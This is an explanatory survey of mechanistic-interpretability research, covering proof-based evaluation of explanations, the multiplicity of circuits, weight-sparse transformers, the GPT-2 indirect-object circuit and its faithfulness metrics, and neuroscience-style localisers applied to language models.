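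### Turning an explanation into a proof

Ablation tests an explanation on a sample of inputs with a particular replacement value, and either choice can make the explanation look better than it is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed the stricter test of using the explanation to prove that the network reaches a certain accuracy. A good explanation should give a short proof and a guaranteed accuracy close to the real one.

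Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so for the inputs 12, 29, 30 and 31, about 73% of the attention goes to 31 and 21% to 30. The order of the inputs and the path that bypasses the head hardly affect the result.

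One can prove a network's accuracy by running it on every possible input, which requires no understanding of how it works. Gross and colleagues compared this method with proofs that use an explanation of the network to avoid most of the computation.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all inputs | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.9% |
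| Use the separate paths through the network | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also use the way attention grows with size | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The 34-million-operation proof relies on checking the paths through the network separately. If the network is right on certain simple inputs with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on more complicated inputs made from the same numbers. Because small numbers get little attention, the shortest proof in the table also treats all sufficiently small numbers alike and assumes that the head copies whichever of them would worsen the output most.

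This is a severe form of ablation, because a proof has to allow for whatever values in the unexplained parts would most reduce the network's performance. A mistaken explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantees were stronger for the networks that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs for assessing the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of a network's mechanism.

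But a good explanation can also yield a weak guarantee. The average network got 99.9% of inputs right, and the account of how it did so was broadly correct, yet the shortest proof in the table guaranteed only 70.2%. Small errors in different parts of a network tend to cancel out, but unless a proof shows why they cancel, it must assume that they add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified four sets of weights separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became useless. This would be a serious problem in a network with many layers. They also admitted that their proofs hadn't led to any fundamentally new insight into the networks.

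Proofs can rank explanations, but they don't show that the highest-ranked one is the only correct explanation. Two explanations that simplify the same network in different ways could both lead to short proofs with strong guarantees.

### Many explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a logical function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

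Researchers found 85 circuits in a small network that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found 45,543 readings in all, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that could carry out its steps. Neurons matched a step only if changing them affected the output exactly as changing that step would. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

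One neuron can be interpreted in several ways. Suppose a neuron's value is the sum of two inputs, each 0 or 1. The neuron is an OR gate if values above 0.5 count as "on", and an AND gate if only values above 1.5 do. Both interpretations are consistent with its activity, and each can form part of a different account of how the network computes XOR.

Some of the 45,543 readings may therefore be more compatible than they seem. The neuron in the example counts how many inputs are 1, and describing it that way removes the need to choose between AND and OR. The number of circuits is harder to dismiss. It partly reflects redundancy, as in the invented "Paris" network, where R, M and O reproduce the behaviour perfectly and R, K and O do so almost perfectly.

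As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. Large models learn many tasks, which gives some reason to hope that their parts have fewer possible interpretations, but these models are also vastly larger than the networks tested.

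Méloux and colleagues couldn't search a large network exhaustively, but they examined the last layers of one that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits there. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. These would differ only in the last few layers, so many could be minor variations on a single explanation.

One reply is that explanations don't have to be unique as long as they work. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe the world in different terms and make identical predictions. If two accounts of a network agree on what it will do and how to change it, an engineer can use either. This is enough for many purposes, but the accounts have to agree on the cases the engineer cares about, which may include cases no one has tested.

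Others may prefer to make the tests stricter. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation in these experiments, and it would be odd to reject an entirely different explanation because it had one extra neuron. Méloux and colleagues think it more promising to require that an explanation account for everything in the network and justify whatever it leaves out, which is close to completeness. They also recommend testing an explanation at several levels, as Vilas and colleagues do.

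It is also possible that the problem occurs only in toy networks. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility, but think that anyone who relies on it should show why the problem would disappear in larger networks.

### Language models with most weights at zero

The text that language models learn from lacks the known mathematical structure of modular addition. To make full analysis possible for such models, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained simpler transformers to predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, and in the sparsest networks only about one weight in a thousand stayed nonzero. This left each neuron with only a few connections, which made the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

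They wrote 20 simple tests in which the network had to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each test, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when every other part of the network was fixed at its average value over the training text. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit severely impaired performance, so its parts were necessary as well as sufficient.

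One circuit closes quotation marks. Python accepts single or double marks around a piece of text, but the closing mark must match the opening one.

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes active at an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark. It copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the text.
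3. That signal raises the score of the matching closing mark.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and individual channels) and nine connections. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections play no part in this task.

Another circuit closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far and adds a second closing bracket if the average is above a threshold. Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.3. With two opening brackets among five tokens, the average is 0.4 and the network correctly closes both. If there are two among 20 tokens, the average is only 0.1 and the network wrongly closes just one.

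Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and found it in the full network. They also made the network close a simple list twice by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it. Longer lists also caused errors in ordinary networks of similar ability. These predictions are stronger evidence than the ablation scores because they concern the full network's behavior on inputs that nobody used to find the circuit.

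The researchers analysed only three of the 20 circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They thought they might have been able to trace the quotation-mark circuit without knowing the task in advance, but doubted they could have done so for the bracket circuit, whose main parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Some nodes still had several functions, particularly in harder tasks.

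A sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary network of similar ability. At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes a network easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights is both easier to interpret and better at predicting code, but the researchers struggled to keep networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They concluded that the method is unlikely ever to produce a model that competes with the best ordinary ones. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the inefficiency "terrible" but values the certainty that each part interacts with only a few others.

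To apply the method to existing models, the team trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each network's activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary network, that network became much more likely to produce the other type. A similar test on punctuation at the end of a line had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary and suggest using bridges to study a narrow but important part of a large model's behaviour, such as deception.

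Later researchers have extended the approach to ordinary prose. *Sparse Transformer* describes a model, trained on short stories, that continues "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat". For 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of no more than 50 neurons gave the expected word at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave it. The median circuit had 12 neurons. Each of these circuits explains only a single example, so it explains less than Gao and colleagues' circuits do.

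Whether such circuits are faithful to the network is now in dispute. Gao and colleagues had warned that replacing parts with their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. Jacob Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026) replicated their main results but also presented evidence that the extracted circuits don't match the computations the network performs. If he is right, the fault may lie in how researchers extract circuits rather than in sparse training.

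*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) starts from individual weights rather than from a task. One weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each, so the paper examines whether a weight has a single explanation that holds across all the training text. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights do, far more than in ordinary networks. Only the nonzero weights matter here, because almost all the weights in a sparse network are zero and a zero weight needs no explanation.

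## One GPT-2 circuit and the tests it was put to

Researchers could explain the networks in the previous section because those networks were tiny or had been trained to have few connections. GPT-2 small, by contrast, was trained only to predict text. Wang and colleagues chose one task it does well, continuing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and tried to trace the whole computation. Researchers call the task indirect object identification because Mary is the sentence's indirect object.

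They generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, which is the network's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to giving "Mary" roughly 35 times the probability of "John". The right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, discarding any that appears twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argued that 26 of the network's 144 attention heads together do much the same.

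### How the heads find the name

The researchers worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly affect the final scores, then for heads that affect those heads. They tested each connection by path patching, which replaces one head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but lets the change reach only a chosen target. If the logit difference falls sharply, the connection matters.

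The table follows the information forwards through the example sentence.

| Class of head | Number | Where it acts | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | "went" | Record that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | second "John" | Look back at the first "John" and record where it was |
| Induction heads | 4 | second "John" | Use the record at "went" to signal that "John" is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
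| S-inhibition heads | 4 | final "to" | Collect this signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | final "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | final "to" | Help to supply the name when the name movers are disabled |

Induction heads were already known for continuing repeated text. They find the earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it, which here would be "went". In this circuit, later heads instead use the induction heads' output as a pointer to a place in the sentence, so a researcher who labelled the induction heads from their usual behaviour would have misjudged their role.

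The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pass on two signals, one for the repeated name and one for its position. To separate them, the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both signals were wrong. The results roughly fitted

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t,

where p is 1 for the correct position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and t is 1 for the correct name signal, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for a reversed one. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the network actually scored −3.16, so it preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Position matters more than twice as much as the name itself.

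The account also predicts that if the network relies on repetition to rule out "John", mentioning Mary twice should cause errors. After the researchers inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the network favoured the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they added a mention of John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their account doesn't explain.

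A larger gap is that the circuit consists only of attention heads. The MLP layers kept running throughout the tests, and disabling all of them except the first made the logit difference negative, at about −1.1. So the explanation covers how information about names moves through the sentence, but not what the MLPs do to it.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let M be the whole network and C the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference after replacing the output of every head outside C with that head's average output on sentences with three unrelated names. These sentences use the same template as the original, so the averages keep its grammar but not the information about which name repeats. M∖K and C∖K are the network and the circuit with a set of heads K disabled. Wang and colleagues set three tests for the circuit.

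- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| should be small for every subset K of C.
- **Minimality:** for every head v in C, there should be some K, not containing v, for which |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large.

On the first test the circuit scored 3.10 against the network's 3.56, or 87%. (A table in the paper's appendix gives 2.62 for the circuit before any head is removed, which would be 74%.)

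The second test can't be run in full, because 26 heads have 2²⁶ subsets, about 67 million. The researchers tried random subsets and then whole classes of heads, and found only small gaps between network and circuit. They also built subsets one head at a time, choosing each head to make the gap as large as possible, and found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the network's entire preference for the right name. One such subset contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The circuit is therefore incomplete, but the researchers couldn't interpret what was missing because they couldn't say what these mixed sets had in common.

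Every head passed the third test, though some only barely. With the other three induction heads disabled, removing the fourth lowered the circuit's score from 2.12 to 0.97. For the two weakest backup heads, the largest drop the researchers found was from 0.45 to 0.41, a difference of about 1% of the network's original score. The test is also lenient, because researchers can choose the K that makes each head look most useful.

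A simpler circuit was faithful but incomplete, like the one proposed for the invented "Paris" network. It had 13 heads: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and two each from the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token classes. Its score was within 0.1 of the whole network's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, so anyone judging by faithfulness and size would have chosen it. But it has no backup or negative heads, so when the name movers are disabled it cannot supply the name, while the whole network still can. The 26-head circuit did better on random subsets and whole classes of heads, though the search for the worst subsets found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

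### Heads that take over after damage

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They disabled all three name movers to check whether they had missed any other name movers, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. (Gong and colleagues later reported a drop of about 11%.) Other heads had taken over the name movers' role, an effect that researchers now call self-repair.

Before the researchers removed the name movers, four of the eight heads in this group behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and the other two attended mainly to "John". The researchers picked the eight because each had an effect above 2%, a threshold they described as arbitrary. After the removal, the negative name movers lowered the right name's score less, and one even began to raise it, so some of the repair came from weaker opposition.

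The researchers guessed, but did not test, that dropout had caused the redundancy. Dropout randomly switched off parts of GPT-2 during training, which would favor arrangements that still work when some parts are missing.

Self-repair keeps the loss to 5%, which makes the name movers look nearly irrelevant even though they directly supply much of the answer in the undamaged network. Path patching avoids this problem by holding the other heads at their original values, so they can't compensate for the change.

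### How the score depends on the test

The 87% depends on several choices that could reasonably have been made differently. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reran the test with other choices. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as connections between heads at particular words, but tested it by disabling whole heads. Disabling connections at the specified words fits the description better, and it raised the median score well above 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit favors the right name over the wrong one by a larger margin than the full network does, whereas a faithful copy would match the network's margin.

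Other changes lowered the score, such as disabling the excluded heads at every word or replacing their outputs with values from single sentences instead of averages. Sentences that mentioned John before Mary scored higher than those that mentioned Mary first. Scores also rose when more sentences were used to compute the averages.

One of these choices is pure arithmetic. Suppose the test has three sentences.

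| Sentence | Network's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as share of network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 75% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.0 | 150% |

Dividing the average of 3.0 by the average of 3.5 gives 86%, while averaging the three shares gives 150%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, which is safer because a sentence on which the network has almost no preference can produce an enormous share. Some real sentences scored tens of thousands of percent. But the invented circuit doesn't score near 86% on any single sentence, and the real circuit's scores also varied widely. The middle half of them spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the network on average but often not on a particular sentence.

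The choice of replacement value can even change which circuit is correct. The same researchers examined a tiny transformer compiled from a written program, so its algorithm was known. At each position it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The connection seems unnecessary when its values are replaced with those from another input, since the information stays intact, but essential when they are set to zero, which destroys it. Three automatic search methods had appeared to fail on this network because their results, found by copying values, were compared with a circuit defined by zeroing. All three perfectly matched the circuit that copying implies.

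So a faithfulness score should be reported with the question it is meant to answer. Zeroing tests whether a circuit includes everything involved in producing "Mary", including whatever determines that a name should come next. Averaging over similar sentences leaves that information in place, so it tests only how the network picks the name. Both questions are sensible, and a circuit that answers one shouldn't be judged a failure for not answering the other.

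### When the better score goes to the worse circuit

If every circuit's score rose or fell together, researchers could still use the scores to compare circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that even this isn't always possible. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits on faithfulness and behaviour. A circuit scores high on faithfulness if it gives every possible output nearly the same probability as the network does. They usually measured behaviour as the share of new prompts on which the circuit and the network give the same answer.

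An invented example with two prompts and two possible names shows how the measures can disagree. The percentages are the probability given to "Mary".

| | Network | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 55% | 70% | 49% |
| Prompt 2 | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | – | −0.050 | −0.004 |
| Same answer as the network | – | 100% | 50% |

Faithfulness here is minus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Circuit B tracks the network's probabilities far more closely, but on the first prompt it gives the right name a probability just under 50%, so it picks the wrong one. Whether B is worse depends on what the explanation is for, and someone studying the network's confidence might prefer it.

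Geng and colleagues ran four automatic search methods on four language-model tasks, including the one with Mary and John. When they replaced excluded connections with values from other prompts, the circuit that scored higher on faithfulness was behaviourally worse in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, by an average of one or two percentage points. Errors could be much larger with other replacement values. In one small network with a known mechanism, they compared the known circuit with altered versions. When they replaced excluded connections with zeros, the worse circuit scored higher in 71.7% of comparisons, and its behaviour was worse by an average of 61 points. Using average values caused no such errors in that network. On the Mary and John task, however, average values gave the wrong ranking in 33.9% of such comparisons, while zeros did so in 3.9%.

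Their explanation is that the replacement values make the circuit run under conditions that never occur in the real network, so the score partly reflects how well the circuit performs under those conditions. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had ranked wrongly and restored some of the excluded connections to their normal values. Faithfulness then ranked the better circuit higher in 96 pairs. They tried up to 50 random choices of connections for each pair, which made success easier, but a choice also had to work on new prompts. The result supports their explanation but doesn't provide a better score, because the restored values may supply information that the circuit can't compute itself.

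The published GPT-2 circuit did rather well in this study, giving the same answer as the whole network on 99% of new sentences. It is therefore a more reliable guide to which name the network favors than to how strongly the network favors it.

### Proofs, and four meanings of "minimal"

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which can form 2¹⁴⁴ different sets, or about 2 × 10⁴³, without counting the connections between them. Testing every set to find the right circuit is therefore impossible, though a more selective search could still work. The number of tests a search needs depends on how a "minimal" circuit is defined.

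Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four meanings. An example adapted from theirs has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six parts:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0.

The symbol ⊕ means XOR, under which two equal terms cancel. The network combines all six parts with XOR, so everything except v₁ cancels and the output is x₂. A circuit is faithful if it also outputs x₂ for every input.

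| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one part whose removal breaks the circuit | all six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

The second row is the most likely to mislead. Removing v₂ and v₃ together does no harm, but removing either one alone breaks that circuit, which makes both seem essential. The third row also calls for caution, because v₂ and v₄ compute the right answer by a needlessly indirect route.

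Adolfi and colleagues, who introduced quasi-minimality, showed that a search can reach this weakest guarantee with a number of tests that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size, or about eight for 144 heads. The number of tests needed for local minimality can grow with the square of the network's size, or around 20,000 for 144 heads.

None of the four meanings matches the minimality test that Wang and colleagues used. If 87% counts as faithful, the 26-head circuit isn't cardinally minimal, because the 13-head circuit is also faithful. A search for the smallest faithful circuit would exclude the backup heads, which a complete account needs. So a circuit proven to be as small as possible may be incomplete, unless the definition of faithfulness also covers damaged networks.

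Hadad and colleagues also put proofs in place of tests on samples, as Gross and colleagues had done for small transformers. They use verification software to prove that the circuit's output stays within a chosen distance δ of the network's for every input in a region:

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for all z within a distance ε of a given input.

Here f_G is the network and f_C is the circuit with its excluded parts held fixed. The proof comes from joining the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network and having the software bound the difference between their outputs. A second guarantee covers every replacement value the excluded parts could take for inputs in a region. Circuits found by sampling could become unfaithful after even tiny changes to the input.

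These experiments used standard image models from verification research, not language models. The guarantee also holds only near the chosen inputs, and "near" is easier to define for pixels than for words.

### A circuit with 189 heads

Gao and Gao applied the same kind of analysis to a larger model and a more flexible ability, learning labels from examples in a prompt. The examples might label pleasant sentences "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar", and the model then has to label a new sentence. Their main model, Qwen3-4B, has 1,152 attention heads.

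1. As the model reads the examples, about twenty heads in the middle layers store each sentence's class at the position of its label.
2. At the end of the prompt, two heads encode the class of the new sentence.
3. About ninety "reader" heads look for labels whose stored class matches, and copy those labels.
4. A separate signal indicates whether any label has appeared more than once. Without it, the readers attend mostly to the start of the prompt and copy nothing useful.
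5. "Copier" heads in the last six layers help turn the result into scores, while about two dozen "brake" heads work against the most recent label.

The brakes resemble GPT-2's negative name movers, but their effect is much easier to explain. The brakes correct for the readers' bias towards recent examples.

To test the circuit, Gao and Gao kept a chosen set of heads and replaced the output of all the others with values from similar prompts. They replaced outputs only at the end of the prompt, so the test relies on the assumption that the model has already stored the examples correctly. They measured the margin, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability for the right label to its probability for the wrong one.

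| Heads kept | Margin, labels like "foo" | Margin, rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 chosen heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Random set of about the same size | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| 189 chosen heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

Gao and Gao describe the 79 heads as keeping about 60% of the margin. The figures in the table give 59% for rare words and 49% for the other labels. The chosen heads still did far better than random ones. But they did no better than random heads or no heads at all when the replacement values were averages over ordinary text, so the result again depended on the choice of replacement value.

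The 189 heads produced more than twice the full model's margin, mainly because many of the excluded heads reduce it. Gao and Gao treat this as evidence that the circuit is complete within the layers that matter. It is good evidence that the 189 heads are sufficient, but they are less faithful than the 79 heads by Wang and colleagues' formula. On labels like "foo", the margin of the 189 heads differs from the model's by 0.89, compared with 0.28 for the 79 heads. A faithful circuit would have to include the excluded heads that reduce the margin, so it would be even larger.

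A circuit of 189 heads is hard to call small, though it contains only 16% of the model's heads, and the GPT-2 circuit's 26 heads are 18% of that network's. (Wang and colleagues give 1.1% for the GPT-2 circuit because they count each head separately at every word.) But the number of roles has stayed small. A few kinds of head explain most of the computation, and the same kinds appear in the two other models that Gao and Gao studied, although different heads fill those roles.

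The evidence for these roles also looks more like the evidence for modules. Disabling any one reader causes a loss of at most 0.09, while disabling twenty together causes a loss of 0.74 and disabling twenty random heads from the same layers causes none. Gao and Gao did not run Wang and colleagues' minimality test, which would show whether each reader matters once others are disabled. Their account does go beyond a module label by describing what the readers take in, what they pass on and when they switch off.

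Gao and Gao first attributed the large numbers of heads to the weakness of each one. No head directly contributes more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. If weakness were the only reason, a few amplified readers could replace the rest. To test this, Gao and Gao disabled 17 of the 20 strongest readers, which lowered the margin by 0.89 on rare-word labels, then multiplied the output of the other three by four. The model was still 0.46 short, and multiplying by eight made it worse. The 17 must therefore carry information that the other three lack and that the label "reader" doesn't describe.

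## Brain-localiser methods applied to language models

Gao and Gao identified their "reader" heads by analysing one behaviour in detail. In *The LLM Language Network* (2024), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues instead started from a broad function, language, and looked for the units that serve it. They used the same sentences that neuroscientists use to find the language network in a person's brain.

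### How the localiser picks units

Neuroscientists define the brain's language network by how regions respond to sentences and non-words rather than by their location, so researchers can apply the same definition to language models.

AlKhamissi and colleagues gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, cut to a maximum of 12 tokens so that both sets had similar lengths. They recorded every unit at the output of every layer. LLaMA-3-8B, for example, has 32 layers with 4,096 units each, or 131,072 units. For each unit they then calculated

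t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240),

where m₁ and m₂ are the average sizes of the unit's activation on sentences and on non-words, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. Two invented units show what this measures.

| Unit | Average on sentences | Average on non-words | Standard deviation (both) | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 |

Unit A scores higher because its responses vary less, even though its two averages are closer together. The researchers ranked all the units by t and called the top 1% the model's language network.

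Every ranking has a top 1%, so this procedure will produce a "network" even in a model with no specialised units. The researchers therefore tested the chosen units on four kinds of new material: sentences, scrambled sentences, grammatical sentences with invented words in place of the main ones, and scrambled versions of those. The brain's language network responds most to ordinary sentences and least to scrambled ones with invented words. The chosen units showed a similar pattern on average, and responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences. Random units did not show this pattern. The chosen units also predicted people's brain activity better than random units did, but only when the researchers used very few of them. With the full 1%, the advantage was no longer statistically significant.

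Each unit in this method is one number in the model's running sum of its components' outputs, so ablating a unit can remove the contributions of many components at once.

### Damage to the language network

AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated the chosen units in ten models and tested the models on three sets of language tasks. SyntaxGym tests syntax, BLiMP tests whether a model can identify which of two sentences is grammatical, and GLUE tests broader understanding. The results below are the published scores averaged across the three sets and ten models.

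| Share of units ablated | Score without language units | Score without random units |
|---|---|---|
| none | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| 0.125% | 61.0% | 73.1% |
| 0.25% | 55.9% | 72.9% |
| 0.5% | 47.8% | 72.5% |
| 1% | 44.8% | 70.9% |

Ablating language units that made up only 0.125% of all units had a large effect, with a Cohen's d (the difference divided by the standard deviation) of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units. With 1% ablated, several models scored about 50% on BLiMP, no better than guessing. When the researchers asked Mistral-7B to continue "The quick brown fox", it finished the sentence correctly with a random 1% of its units ablated, but with its language units ablated it mostly repeated the word "fool".

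Within GLUE, the models lost much more of their ability to judge whether a sentence is acceptable or a review is positive than of their ability to decide whether a passage answers a question. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the less affected tasks rely on other units. Alternatively, the models may already have been weak at some of those tasks and so had less ability to lose.

Ablating 0.125% of units lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by only 1.6 percentage points, but lowered Gemma-2B's from 69.7% to 45.4%. In Gemma-2B, 0.125% is just 46 units.

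Hanna and colleagues warn that localisers tend to select units with unusually large values, and that removing these units can impair almost anything a model does. It is more likely that the 46 language units include some of these than that they contain most of a model's grammar. A random sample will usually miss such units because they are rare. The random units also came from anywhere in the model, while the language units were concentrated in certain layers. A fairer control would use random units from the same layers with equally large values.

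Even with that control, the experiment would not show that the units serve only language. People with damage to their language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about what others believe, which is one reason neuroscientists consider those areas specialised. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce this separation. A model without its language units can't understand its instructions, so it fails every task presented in words.

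### Weaker results for arithmetic and beliefs

The same team tried localisers for two other brain networks. The multiple demand network becomes more active as tasks of many kinds get harder. To find its counterpart in a model, the team compared the model's activations on 100 hard sums and 100 easy ones. The theory of mind network is active when people think about what others believe or want. To find its counterpart, the team compared activations on ten stories about people with false beliefs and ten about out-of-date photographs, maps or signs.

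Only three of ten models showed signs of specialised units for reasoning, and only four for theory of mind. Some of these signs were weak. The researchers expected ablating the reasoning units to lower accuracy more on harder mathematics problems. In Phi-3.5-Mini, one of the three, ablation lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points on the easiest problems and by less than five on the hardest. This does not match the prediction, although accuracy on the hardest problems was already near the 25% expected from guessing, so it had little room to fall.

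The results for theory of mind depended heavily on the model. Ablating the localised units reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy on questions about false beliefs from 79% to 64%, while ablating random units reduced it to 70%. In Phi-3.5-Mini, both kinds of ablation reduced accuracy from 51% to about 18%. In Qwen2.5-3B, ablating random units reduced accuracy from 82% to 47%, while ablating the localised units reduced it only to 77%.

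The choice of contrast may explain some of this. The hard sums used numbers between 100 and 200 and the easy ones used numbers up to 20, so the localiser could select units that respond to longer numbers. It could also miss units that matter for arithmetic, because a unit that is equally important for hard and easy sums may respond equally to both and have a t-value close to zero.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested these two localisers more strictly in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They tested each localiser on three benchmarks, using 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters, including five that could also process images. In each model, they set the top 1% of units to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing random units or the units least active during the task.

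Ablating the localised units did not do significantly more damage than ablating the controls on any of the six benchmarks. On one mathematics benchmark, ablating the least active units did significantly more damage than ablating either the localised or the random units. The researchers also tested whether each localiser's units were specific to its own subject. On all three theory of mind benchmarks, ablating the units found with sums did more damage than ablating the units found with stories about beliefs.

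If the labels "mathematics" and "theory of mind" were right, each group should have mattered more for its own subject, a pattern called a double dissociation. Jamaa and colleagues questioned whether the method can find causally important units. They recommended using more varied stimuli, such as logic puzzles and memory tasks alongside sums, and looking at activity inside each layer as well as at its output. They did not retest the language localiser, so their results do not overturn the much larger effects that AlKhamissi and colleagues found for language.

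A wider range of stories has since produced slightly better results for theory of mind. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write 100 new items for each type of story, modelled on materials from brain studies. Some of their contrasts were very closely matched. In one, two players bargain over money and a computer error changes an offer. Both conditions use the same story, but the question is either what a player believes about the offer or how much money he will receive.

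They also tried a stricter way to choose units. They compared each type of mental-state story with each type of control separately, rather than pooling the types, and scored each unit by its lowest t. A unit with a t of 5 against stories about outdated photographs but only 0.5 against descriptions of people would score 0.5. This should exclude units that respond to some irrelevant difference between two types of story. The stricter rule selected many of the same units, and ablating them had about the same effect.

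Across 20 models, ablating the localised units did slightly more harm than ablating the same number of control units, which barely responded to the contrast. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, ablating the localised units reduced performance on theory of mind by 0.25, only 0.06 more than ablating the control units did. Ablating units with no apparent connection to beliefs therefore did about three quarters as much damage. If the scale is log-odds, as is usual for such models, 0.06 corresponds to about 1.4 percentage points for a model with 60% accuracy.

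Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether models use the same units for pragmatics, which is understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words. The localised units had a similarly small advantage there, 0.07 out of 0.30, which the researchers call suggestive evidence that the two abilities share parts. But the advantage appeared for only three of their eight localisers, and not for the ones based on communication, which should be the most relevant to pragmatics. They also couldn't show that the units mattered more for pragmatics than for general language ability.

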